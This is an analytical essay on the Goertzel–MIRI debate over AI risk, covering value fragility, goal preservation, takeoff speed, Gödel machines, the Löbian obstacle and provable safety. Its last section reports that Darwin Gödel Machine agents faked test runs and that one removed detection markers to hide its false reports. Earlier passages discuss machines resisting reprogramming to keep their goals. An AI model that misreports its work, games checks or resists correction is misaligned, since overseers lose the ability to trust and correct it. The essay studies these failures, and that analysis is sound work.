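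The damage done by leaving a value out of a machine's goals depends largely on how widely the machine searches. If it chooses among ordinary options, the omission may do little harm, since those options tend to contain a fair amount of everything people care about. A machine that searches an enormous range of options for the highest score will give up any amount of the missing value for a small gain in something it counts. Bostrom called the result perverse instantiation, and one of his examples resembles Yudkowsky's microscopic smiles. An AI told to make us smile paralyses our faces into smiles, and when its makers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles.

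Goertzel replied in 2015 that such examples count against one way of building AI, in which programmers give the machine an explicit utility function, or numerical measure of success, to maximise. He suggested that a different kind of system might absorb complex values implicitly by interacting with people, though he acknowledged that it could still learn the wrong lessons.

MIRI thought the right design would remove much of the fragility. It recommended "indirect normativity", Bostrom's term for having the AI work out what is right by studying and idealising people's own judgements, as in Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition. MIRI expected two projects that both did this correctly to get about equally good results, even if one had researchers who were 20 per cent nicer and kinder. Both sides therefore believed that a machine with a good enough way of learning could tolerate errors in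 what its makers told it. Goertzel thought growing up among people might provide such a way of learning, while MIRI thought it was an unsolved problem whose solution researchers could not yet describe, even for a computer with infinite power.

### Whether a machine would keep its goals

Even a machine that learned the right values would have to keep them while it rewrote itself. Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 paper on "basic AI drives" that most advanced AIs would try to keep their goals, and Bostrom later argued the same. Their reasoning extends Yudkowsky's point about the AI that resists reprogramming because it wants to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. A planning machine judges any change to itself by its current goals, whatever they are, so it has a reason to refuse a change that would make it stop pursuing them.

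In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Wang disagreed with this account of intelligent systems. He said that an adaptive system uses its beliefs to derive new goals from its initial ones. Because its knowledge is always incomplete, the new goals need not follow logically from the old ones. They can conflict with one another and may come to dominate the system's decisions. Similarly, he said, humanity does not follow logically from human biology. Wang thought designers could implant any initial goals they liked, but that controlling the system's eventual goals would require controlling all of its experience, which is impossible in practice.

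Muehlhauser agreed that a machine's instrumental goals, the ones it adopts as means to something else, would change with experience, but he held that the machine would still protect its final goals, for the reason Bostrom gave. His reply depends on the machine keeping a lasting distinction between means and ends, which Wang denied. Goertzel also expected a machine's goals to drift. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes so much computation that any real system would run partly on processes those goals do not control.

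Omohundro and Bostrom give a good reason to think that an agent with clear final goals would want to keep them. Their argument does not show that the agent could do so, or that the first powerful AGIs would be agents of this kind. MIRI itself expected some would not be. It warned that an intelligence explosion might begin with crude machines that rewrite themselves through genetic algorithms. These algorithms make variations and keep the ones that score well, but they do not preserve any particular set of goals. A Friendly AI would then have to be more careful about changing itself than the simplest machine that could start an explosion.

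Goertzel also raised an objection about competition, but his position was inconsistent. In 2012 he said that Omohundro's argument seemed to hold for a population of separate AIs competing for resources, but that he did not expect such a population. In 2015 he argued that even in a competition the winners would probably be systems that did not care about preserving their goals, because they would be free to create the most powerful successors they could. The later argument is better, because a machine that insists on passing on its goals has fewer successors to choose from. However, Bostrom's reason for preserving goals applies just as well to a machine with no competitors.

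There is reason to worry whether machines preserve their goals or drift from them. If they preserve their goals, any mistake in those goals becomes permanent once nobody can correct the machine. In a short version of the Scary Idea based on this point, a reader of the 2012 dialogue with Goertzel argued that a hard takeoff would give the AI enormous power, that its goals would become fixed once it understood itself, and that the result would be horrible unless those goals already included everything that matters to people. If goals drift, good ones can drift too. Goertzel accepted in 2015 that a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals, left free to modify itself, would probably end up pursuing different ones. But he expected its experience of humans and the world to shape the new goals, so he disputed that they would probably lead it to exterminate people.

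### How fast a takeoff would be

Goertzel's disagreement with the Institute about takeoff was narrower than a reader of his essay might think. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, though he gave no odds for it. He considered it very unlikely until some AGI had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. He expected progress to be somewhat gradual up to that point and fast afterward. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and Goertzel agreed with Bostrom that the gap would be shorter than sixteen years. He had also written an article called "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable".

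The two camps mainly disagreed about how much warning people would get. If an intelligence explosion can start from a crude system that nobody recognises as intelligent, Goertzel may have no time to study his toddler-level AIs.

Yudkowsky considered the speed of takeoff unsettled. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) set out several open questions about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intelligence a machine gets by using its intelligence to improve itself. He noted that these questions had received little attention, although they seemed highly relevant to policy.

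As with the program that speeds up its own searches, whether improvement runs away depends on the returns, and a small difference in them can change the outcome. Suppose that an improvement worth one unit allows a machine to find further improvements worth *r* units, that these lead to *r*² more, and so on. When *r* is less than 1, the total comes to 1/(1 − *r*). A value of 0.5 gives two units in total and a value of 0.9 gives ten, after which the process dies out unless people add something new. When *r* reaches 1, the feedback sustains itself and the total grows without limit. Systems with values of 0.9 and 1.1 might look similar in their first few rounds. The value can also fall as the machine uses up the easy improvements, so an explosion that has begun may still stop.

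The share of AI research that AI carries out can be a misleading measure of how close takeoff is. If machines do 80 per cent of the work instantly and people do the other 20 per cent at their old pace, research goes five times as fast. Making the machines better at the work they already do adds no further speed, because all the remaining time is spent on human work. If machines do 99 per cent, research can go a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last part of the work, so machines could be doing most AI research while humans still set its pace. Finding out whether the feedback sustains itself requires measuring how much each generation of systems speeds up the making of the next.

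The speed of a takeoff is also separate from its result. Bostrom described a fast takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days, as one in which the game is already lost before anyone notices anything unusual. Goertzel objected that this assumed the new machine would be bad for humans. His objection is sound, because a fast takeoff makes mistakes in the machine's goals harder to correct, but someone still has to show that there would be mistakes.

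### From "possible" to "highly likely"

MIRI expected an indifferent machine to harm people because most final goals lead to some of the same instrumental goals. A machine needs matter and energy whether it wants to fill a galaxy with happy beings or with paperclips, and people are made of matter it could use. Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would probably pursue such goals. Goertzel asked whether this meant 90 per cent of them, 10 per cent or 0.01 per cent, and said that nobody knew enough to give even a rough figure. The machines people build might also belong to a different group from the ones Bostrom described. He added that far more advanced AGIs might go somewhere humans cannot detect and leave us alone. That seems unlikely, since they would also have to leave the resources here untouched.

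Goertzel's main complaint was that the Institute's members moved from "possible" to "highly likely" without an argument. Some made-up numbers show how difficult that move is. Suppose that there is a 0.8 chance of a hard takeoff. If one happens, there is a 0.8 chance that the machine's goals are incompatible with human survival, and if they are, a 0.8 chance that it succeeds in acting on them. The chance of disaster by this route is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, even though someone who accepted all three figures would probably feel quite pessimistic. To reach 0.9, each step would need a probability of nearly 0.97. The same difficulty arises with Goertzel's own wording, in which a hard takeoff is only "fairly likely", because a disaster that depends on the takeoff cannot be likelier than the takeoff itself.

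One can reply that 0.51 covers only one route, and that others, such as AI destroying humanity after a slow takeoff, might add to the total. In the illustration, the chance that no hard takeoff occurs is 0.2. If a slow takeoff is certain in that case, and the other two steps are just as likely as before, this route adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.13. The total is then 0.64, the same as it would be without the takeoff premise.

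However, the reply weakens the theory-first case, because a slow takeoff gives people time to notice and correct problems, which should make the other two steps less likely. One also cannot simply add up the routes, because they all depend on the same mistake. If the makers got the machine's goals right, a slow takeoff would be as harmless as a fast one. Muehlhauser came close to the several-routes argument in 2012, when he said that an intelligence explosion was "a convergent outcome of many paths the future may take". But having many paths to an explosion supports only the takeoff premise, since it does not make the explosion more likely to end badly.

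At Rutgers, Salamon fell back on the position that a danger does not have to be highly likely to justify great caution. Even a one in ten chance of extinction, she argued, would be an excellent reason to delay most technologies. Goertzel thought this was a different and far blander claim than the one she had started with. He also thought delay carried risks, since AGI might cure diseases and protect people from dangerous uses of nanotechnology and biotechnology. He joked that avoiding beneficial AGI because of speculative worries amounted to "killing my grandma". If disaster is moderately likely rather than nearly certain, what is lost by waiting matters, and one has to ask whether theoretical work would reduce the risk enough to outweigh that loss.

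### The search for a written argument

In 2010 Goertzel complained that no clear argument existed, having at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had published on these subjects. He promised to revise his post if someone sent him such an argument. Michael Anissimov, a long-time member of the Institute's staff, told him he would write up a systematic case but had not done so by March 2012. Others told Goertzel that the arguments were implicit in Yudkowsky's blog and that he should study it long and hard. Goertzel wanted the care usual in analytic philosophy and did not demand mathematics. His model was "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", in which the philosopher David Chalmers set out the case for an intelligence explosion. In the dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel asked the Institute to repudiate the Scary Idea publicly, argue for it rigorously or admit that it was an intuition.

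On 11 March 2012 Muehlhauser acknowledged that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, "at least, not to my satisfaction". He shared Goertzel's frustration and intended to write the arguments up. He said he would defend whatever he believed after formalising them, which might not be the Scary Idea. He did not concede that the idea was wrong or that no good argument for it existed.

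Muehlhauser offered "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", which he had written with Salamon, as the Institute's latest statement of its basic ideas. The paper makes three core claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that there is a good chance vastly superhuman AI would follow, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion "could destroy everything we value" while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. Goertzel agreed with nearly all of it and called it "plain vanilla Singularitarianism". The paper claims only that disaster is possible, not that it is probable. It makes a case for taking the danger seriously, which Goertzel already did, and Muehlhauser accepted that it did not argue for the positions peculiar to the Institute.

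Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was the careful philosophical treatment that both men had wanted. Goertzel praised it as more rigorous and sober than anything from the Institute, but found its arguments no stronger. He complained that Bostrom titled a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" when it only showed that doom was plausible, and that Bostrom repeatedly moved from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification. But by Goertzel's account, the book never states outright that AGI built through ordinary science and engineering would probably kill everyone. If Bostrom never made that claim, his book can hardly count as a failed attempt to prove it.

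MIRI published *Four Background Claims* in July 2015 to make explicit what its staff took for granted when they called their mission important. The first claim is that humans have a very general ability to solve problems and achieve goals across diverse domains.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a much bolder claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and insisted that the title was not hyperbole. As quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics site at the University of Texas, the central claim concerns an artificial superintelligence built by any group anywhere "using anything remotely like current techniques". The Scary Idea applied to every design that lacked a proof of safety, including designs nobody had thought of yet, whereas the book's claim is about existing methods and can be partly tested against what they produce. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*,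 a hostile review in Reason, nevertheless accused the two men of relying on thought experiments and "unexamined premises".

Goertzel published his answer, *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, in his newsletter *Eurykosmotron* on 1 October 2025, and said it reached largely the same conclusion as his 2010 post. He agreed that nobody can be certain AGI will not cause human extinction, but denied that this uncertainty supports the claim in the book's title. He argued that AGIs would be our "mind children", starting out with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. He accused Yudkowsky of treating intelligence as pure optimisation and ignoring the social experience that shapes actual minds.

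His newer argument was that an AGI developed and governed by thousands or millions of people would be far less likely to have narrow, destructive goals than one under a single owner. This might well prevent a small group from deliberately giving AGI selfish goals. It does less to solve the book's problem, because if nobody knows how to give a machine the goals they intend, letting a million people vote on those goals would not change that.

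A reader commented that Goertzel was wrong to say the book treated beneficial AGI as impossible, because it made that claim only about systems built with something like current techniques. Goertzel also distrusted those techniques. He wrote that bigger language models would not lead to AGI, and that his team was designing its own system, Hyperon, very differently, partly to make it more capable of reflection and moral agency. He still expected human-level AGI by about 2029. The book's claim would therefore apply to Hyperon only if Hyperon resembled current systems in whatever makes them dangerous, and Goertzel does not examine what that might be in his response.

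## What can be proved about a machine that rewrites itself

Goertzel complained in his 2010 essay that the people who demanded a "provably" safe AGI rarely explained what they meant by the word. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under some assumptions. In the version IEET published, he guessed that "provably safe" might mean that an AGI's safety follows from mathematical arguments together with assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. He did not know whether that party was meant to be the great majority of scientists or the Singularity Institute itself.

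### What the theorems would be about

Yudkowsky gave a narrower answer at the 2013 strategy meeting, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He wanted theorems "about the reasoning processes and not about the environment". He did not want to describe the outside world in logic and prove how the machine would fare in it, because the world is uncertain and the machine should reason about it with probabilities. One might prove, for example, that the machine revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation for any real machine, so the theorem would have to be weaker. It might show that the machine can expect each change to its code to improve its approximation of the rule.

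Such a theorem would rule out a machine rewriting itself into one that reasons badly or pursues different goals. The machine could still be wrong about the weather, or about what somebody wants for dinner.

Yudkowsky cared most about that failure because small risks accumulate. He made this argument in a comment on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, in which Sotala and a co-author criticized the Institute's plan. If each self-modification independently has a chance *p* of corrupting the machine's goals, the chance that the goals survive *n* modifications is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Yudkowsky imagined a billion modifications. The goals would then have practically no chance of surviving if *p* were one in a million, and about a 37 per cent chance if it were one in a billion. A 99 per cent chance would require *p* to be about one in a hundred billion, which nobody could establish by ordinary testing.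 But a computer chip is a highly deterministic environment, so Yudkowsky thought the machine might be able to base each change on something like a proof and avoid a fresh risk every time.

He denied that this amounted to demanding perfect safety. When Steinhardt asked him in 2013 about a 99.999 per cent chance of success, he said he would accept it.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on every change carrying the same risk. A machine that gets better at checking its work may make later changes more safely. If the first change has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2 per cent however many changes follow. A cautious machine might also make far fewer than a billion changes to the parts that hold its goals. Proofs would remove the risk that accumulates with each change, but not the risk that an assumption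 they all share is mistaken.

A machine that rewrites itself can't check its goals against the world to see whether a change has damaged them. Yudkowsky thought it would notice damage to its beliefs, because if it predicted that things fall upward, observation would soon prove it wrong. But if 10 per cent of its utility function changed by accident, no observation would show that the change was a mistake, even with the other 90 per cent intact. He expected only a tenth of the work on Friendly AI to go into the "meta-utility function", the rule by which the machine works out what to value. The other nine tenths would go into making the rest of the AI keep that rule working as it improved itself.

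This does not require a proof for everything in the machine. Yudkowsky did not mind how a proof-searching component worked inside, as long as something else checked its output and the component could not break out and damage the rest of the system. He was also fairly relaxed about opaque statistical components that only formed beliefs, such as a vision system. He became nervous when a component chose policies directly, and much more so when those policies included changes to the machine itself. Steinhardt thought literal proofs were an extreme case, and that a designer could use a black box's output without proving it correct or accepting it blindly.

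### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) had already described a program that can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

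The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever the programmers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. It works as follows:

1. The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. Each can also propose a piece of replacement code, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*.
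2. These programs can extend a proof only with an axiom, a valid inference from earlier lines, or a direct reading of the machine's own memory.
3. The searcher looks for a "target theorem", which states that running *switchprog* at a certain time gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing the search.
4. If it finds one while there is still time to act, it hands control to *switchprog*, which may rewrite all the software, including the searcher.

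The third step compares rewriting the code now with leaving it alone. If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching, so the value of that option already includes any better rewrite it might find later. A target theorem therefore shows that changing now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal" in this sense, though the new program may not be the best one possible. His proof also assumes that the axioms are consistent, because inconsistent axioms prove everything.

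The machine only has to work out which option is better, not the exact utility of each. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines will save more time than the change takes. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, an agent has an empty fridge at 8:00 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. It can prove that it should set out now and plan the details of the route later.

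A Gödel machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the old one. Omohundro predicted that most advanced AIs would protect their goals in this way, and a Gödel machine has the rule written into its code. The rule protects whatever goal the axioms define. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which a machine earns the most reward by repeatedly activating its pleasure centre as fast as possible. There it might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because it no longer needs to think. He also offers a relaxed version that accepts a change once the machine has proved that it will not make things worse. This version does not protect anything the programmers forgot to include in the utility function, since a change that destroys it does not count as worse.

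Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful, and that one can construct environments where it can never prove any improvement useful. This troubled him less than it might trouble a builder, because he thought humans can't do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists.

The search can also be extremely slow. It divides its time among possible proof-writing programs, giving less to longer ones. In a language with 64 instructions, a program of 20 instructions is one of about 10³⁶ possibilities (64²⁰). By Schmidhuber's formula, the search could take roughly 10³⁶ times as many steps as that program needs to write its proof. He calls the search optimal because this factor doesn't grow as the problems get harder. The machine can speed up its searcher, but it has to use the slow searcher to find the proof for that improvement.

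### The Löbian obstacle

Schmidhuber's theorem applies once the machine has found a proof, but it doesn't establish that the machine can find one for the most important kind of rewrite, a more capable successor that will also act on proofs. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They called an agent "tiling" if it approves successors that share its essential properties, which then repeat from one generation to the next like tiles across a floor.

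Suppose an agent reasons in a formal theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. It acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. It is considering building a successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. The successor is supposed to be smarter, so the agent cannot predict its actions and check them one at a time. The agent knows only that the successor will prove in T that an action is safe before taking it. To approve the successor, the agent has to infer "this action is safe" from "T proves that this action is safe".

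That step looks harmless, since the agent relies on T for everything it does. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a consistent theory like T can establish "if T proves φ, then φ" only for statements φ that it can already prove outright. Write □φ for "T proves φ", and suppose that T proves □φ → φ. The argument then runs:

1. Gödel's technique allows us to construct a sentence L that is equivalent in T to "if T proves L, then φ", or □L → φ.
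2. If T proves L, then it proves □L → φ. It also proves □L, because a theory like T can verify its own proofs. Together these give a proof of φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □φ.
3. We supposed that T proves □φ → φ. Joining this to the previous step, T proves □L → φ.
4. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T therefore also proves □L, and by step 3 it proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the argument gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a theory which proves its own consistency is inconsistent. An agent whose theory certified all its own proofs could therefore prove that any action was safe, even the worst one. But an agent with a consistent theory cannot approve a successor of equal logical strength on general grounds, and checking each of the successor's actions in advance would defeat the purpose of building something smarter.

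The parent could use a stronger theory than its child. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each later theory, up to T₁₀, add to the previous one the principle that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉, because T₁₀ includes the principle that T₉'s proofs are correct. That successor can approve one that uses T₈. The tenth successor uses T₀, and it cannot approve an eleventh. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ gives a thousand generations. Even an infinite starting level gives only finitely many generations, because any descending sequence of such levels ends after finitely many steps.

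A self-improving machine that used the descending chain would also be able to prove less with every generation. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a monster that grows new ones, and the player always wins in the end. T₀ can prove this for a hydra of any particular height, but T₁ can also prove the general statement for all heights, which T₀ cannot.

The opposite arrangement, in which each theory certifies a stronger one above it, fails in its simplest form. T₀ can prove that each of its own proofs has a counterpart in the next theory up. Since T₀ certifies that theory, it also certifies its own proofs in general, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

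Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two technical ways around the obstacle, though few people would want a powerful machine to reason in either way. The first repairs the ascending arrangement by adding a condition that T₀ can verify for each number separately but not for all numbers at once. The resulting theory is consistent, but it contains a theorem that standard set theory is contradictory, a claim that almost every mathematician believes is false. The second adds an unspecified number *k* that falls by one with each generation, and lets an agent rely on its successor's proofs as long as *k* is above zero. The designers know that *k* can be as large as they like, but the agent cannot prove that *k* has not reached zero.

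It is less clear how much the obstacle matters outside formal logic. Mathematicians use Peano arithmetic without a proof, within arithmetic, that it is consistent, and they have found no contradiction in a long period of use. A machine could accept its theory on similar evidence. This need not bring back Yudkowsky's accumulating risk, because a theory that is sound in the first generation is equally sound in the billionth. Programmers could also instruct the machine to accept successors that use T. But then every descendant would have to keep T, and improving the machine's logic would require some way to judge the replacement. The obstacle is serious for a machine that has to justify every part of itself, but less so if its makers fix some part permanently.

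### What later work repaired

A machine that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements can be highly confident in its own conclusions without claiming to prove them all correct. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not use this to show that any agent would approve its successors.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI developed the most important theory of this kind in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm assigns a probability to a mathematical statement before anyone has proved or refuted it. Each probability acts as a market price. At 0.60, a trader can pay 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the statement turns out to be true. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Over time, the prices of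 provable statements approach 1, and the algorithm's current probabilities come to closely match the ones it expects to assign in the future.

Logical induction therefore solved much of the problem of self-trust for beliefs, but it did less for machines that have to act. Its guarantees describe long-run behavior, without a useful limit on how many mistakes come first. An agent also has to choose what to do and decide whether to let a successor choose. The *tiling agents* index page lists a June 2018 post titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

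*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) addresses the problem of action with updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent that follows this theory does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. In one example, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that follows a more conventional decision theory refuses. If that agent thinks about the game in advance, it has a reason to rewrite itself into one that pays. The updateless agent would pay anyway, so it has no reason to change.

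Demski and colleagues generalised this into two theorems. In the first, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, one action for every observation it might ever make. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it decides. Then for any plan that involves self-modification, there is an equally good plan with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This comes close to avoiding the original question, because the agent makes all its decisions at once and there is no later, smarter agent to trust.

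The second theorem covers a more realistic agent that makes one decision at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, has its memory of the choice erased, and then presses again. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it believes the chance that it chooses red on the other press is more than two-thirds, it expects to earn more by choosing red, and it may settle for $5. To get their theorem, Demski and colleagues assume that the agent never faces such a trap. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent ends up trusting itself only because it is assumed to think well of its own decisions. They present their results as mathematical sketches and say that such theorems have a long way to go before they can offer significant practical advice.

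Both theorems also allow an agent to be indifferent between changing itself and staying the same, much as Schmidhuber's relaxed machine accepts any change that does no harm by its own standard. And proving that an agent has no motive to change itself does not protect against a programming error that changes it anyway.

### Physics, values and mistaken proofs

Goertzel had doubted in 2010 that provably safe AGI was possible, and his reasons go beyond the technical problem of self-trust. He pointed out that real computers are physical objects, not mathematical ones, and that people understand them through laws of physics that they revise from time to time. The next revision could make a proof irrelevant. He also imagined aliens who are waiting for us to reach an IQ of 333 so that they can swoop down and eat us, a possibility that no proof can rule out.

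The objection about aliens is a good one against any claim to have proved that the future will go well, but it does not affect a theorem about whether a machine will keep its goals, which is the kind Yudkowsky described three years later. The objection from physics still applies to his proposal, because his theorems would need an accurate model of the chip, and chips sometimes fail. It has less force, though, because engineers know far more about how a transistor behaves than about how the whole world does. Muehlhauser said at the 2013 meeting that designers would also need redundant hardware, so that a cosmic ray could not do serious damage. He compared the plan to existing systems in which programmers formally verify the core of the decision-making software but cannot "formally verify against the universe".

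Goertzel's objection about values is harder to answer. Even if someone proved that a certain kind of AGI would always pursue a goal G, nobody knows how to turn "safety" or "Friendliness" into a precise G. He thought people grasp human values mostly through empathy, habit and remembered experience, and that the results of the upbringing he wanted for machines would be hard to guarantee.

One can separate the two problems, as Yudkowsky did when he divided the work into a tenth and nine tenths. A method for preserving goals would be useful whichever goal people eventually chose. But it would also make a mistaken goal permanent, so it is valuable only when combined with either a solution to the part of the problem Goertzel considered nebulous or a goal that includes accepting correction.

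Sotala argued that a Friendliness proof might contain a mistake, and that even a correct one would apply to an idealised design, which programmers would have to compromise on to get a working system. A provably Friendly AI would therefore need the same practical safeguards as any other. The critique compared a strategy with a 10 per cent chance of perfect safety to one with a 40 per cent chance of a 40 per cent promise of safety, which works out at 16 per cent.

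Yudkowsky rejected the second pair of numbers. He said he had seen many people propose informal safety schemes that seemed to them to have a 40 per cent chance of working, and that he knew the real chance was zero. He believed that only someone who insisted on a higher standard would think about a design long enough to discover why it fails. He advised isolating one part of the problem and finding a solution that one can *know* is a solution. This is sensible research advice, but the zero is his own judgement, which his comment doesn't prove.

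A cryptography researcher backed him on one point, saying that no professional in that field hopes for perfect safety. But the researcher also recalled a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it, which supports Sotala's demand for a second line of defence. Yudkowsky accepted some safeguards, such as a tripwire that detects when the machine starts looking for ways to deceive its programmers. He wanted the programmers to treat such a warning as a reason to abandon the failed approach, and thought it suicidal to patch the problem and carry on. Keeping a tripwire in place after the machine rewrites itself is also an unsolved problem, because the machine has to prefer being stopped and examined in those circumstances to continuing.

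### Whether an intelligent machine can come with a guarantee

In 2006 Legg argued that it might be impossible to prove a powerful AI Friendly, because some facts about complicated programs cannot be proved. Yudkowsky's essay "Knowability of FAI" argues the opposite, with much the same reasoning as his later point about multiplication circuits.

Schmidhuber faced the same objection, since Rice's theorem might seem to limit a Gödel machine to proving trivial improvements. He replied that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. Both replies show that a proof could exist, but they leave open a version of Legg's worry, that any design powerful enough to be useful may be too complex to prove safe.

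Wang raised a more general objection in his dialogue with Muehlhauser. By his definition, an intelligent system always lacks some of the knowledge and resources it needs, so it could do harm out of ignorance in a new situation even if its makers agreed on the right goals and found a way to enforce them. He did not think using logic or probability theory in the design would help, because a claim that a system is safe is a conclusion about the world, which evidence can strongly support but never prove. In his view, keeping the system's goals, knowledge and resources fixed could guarantee safety, but would make it an ordinary, unintelligent computer.

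Muehlhauser agreed that nobody could predict exactly what an AGI would do, but he thought people could predict what it would achieve if they knew its final goals and it had enough knowledge and resources. For example, he would be confident that a superintelligent machine would finish *Super Mario Bros.* within thirty minutes if that were its only final goal, whichever buttons it pressed.

Wang is right that no theorem can guarantee the consequences of an action in a world the machine does not fully understand. But an adaptive system can still have parts that don't adapt. A chess program can keep learning new strategies while a fixed piece of code prevents it from making illegal moves, and one can prove that this code works. The disagreement is about whether a general intelligence could have a fixed part that controls its goals. Wang, who expected a system's derived goals to take over, thought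 it could not.

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, defends a similar view in *Position Paper* (2025). He argues that autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning make an AGI useful but also enable it to deceive and disobey, and that experience could gradually erase whatever good behaviour its makers gave it. He concludes that perfect alignment is impossible in principle. The best we can hope for is "bounded alignment", behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost all the humans it affects, which is about what we expect from well-behaved people and trained animals.

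This standard is reasonable for a robot waiter, one of Minai's own examples, but more worrying for a machine that can improve itself. Minai also thinks that even fairly limited AGIs could keep making themselves more capable. We can live with people who almost always behave well because the damage from one person's lapse is usually limited. A reader of Wang's dialogue made the same point by asking how dangerous an average person would be with significantly superhuman power. If a guarantee is impossible, that may be as good a reason not to build the machine as to relax the standard.

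### GOLEM

Goertzel did not reject goal preservation as an engineering aim. He had sketched a design for it, called GOLEM, and in 2010 he wrote that GOLEM was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute's researchers had made public.

GOLEM keeps some parts fixed and lets the others improve. A goal evaluator scores possible future worlds. A searcher looks for better programs to run the system, and a predictor estimates which worlds each candidate would bring about. A fixed control program installs the candidate whose expected results score highest. The control program can also replace the searcher and the predictor with better ones, after testing new predictors against records of the past. Goertzel wanted the system to be "steadfast", meaning it either keeps pursuing its original goals or stops acting.

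Because the evaluator and the control program never change, GOLEM does not have to prove that their replacements are trustworthy, which avoids much of the Löbian obstacle. But the design depends on its predictor. A predictor that was accurate in the past may fail when the machine gains new abilities, and the control program would then install a harmful program because the predictor wrongly forecast good results. Goertzel himself called GOLEM only a "possible path" to provable safety.

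Goertzel did not build GOLEM because it would need too much computation. It has to search through a vast number of programs and estimate what each would do to the world, and he called it "horribly computationally inefficient" beside OpenCog. He strongly suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic resources would have to be unpredictable to some degree, a view he based on neuroscience, his practical design work and his theoretical work on GOLEM. If he was right, there may be no design that people can both prove safe and run with realistic resources. However, his evidence was mostly his own experience as a designer, and it does not rule out a practical machine with a small, predictable core.

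### Tests in place of proofs

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code but drops the requirement of proof. The program is a coding agent, which consists of a language model plus the software that lets it read and edit files and run commands. The agent can rewrite this software, but the language model stays the same. The system keeps an archive of agents, picks one as a parent, and has it propose and write a change to its own code. It then tests the new agent on programming tasks. Agents that still work join the archive even if they score worse than their parents, because a poor design may lead to a good one several generations later.

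The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which tests coding in several programming languages. The gains came from changes such as improving its editing tools and comparing several attempted solutions. Schmidhuber's machine would have had to prove in advance that each change was worth making. Nobody knows how to write axioms that describe a language model well enough for such a proof, so these improvements could not have been made without tests.

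Zhang and colleagues also saw agents cheat. Some agents claimed to have run tests they had not run, and produced false records of the results. When the researchers tried using the system to reduce these false reports, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detection program relied on, which hid its false reports. The researchers found this because they had kept a record of every change.

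Whether proof would have prevented the cheating depends on what the machine had to prove. If a Gödel machine's utility function penalized detected false reports, the machine could correctly prove that removing the markers would improve its score. The fault was in the measure of success, and a proof would only have made the machine more certain to exploit that measure.

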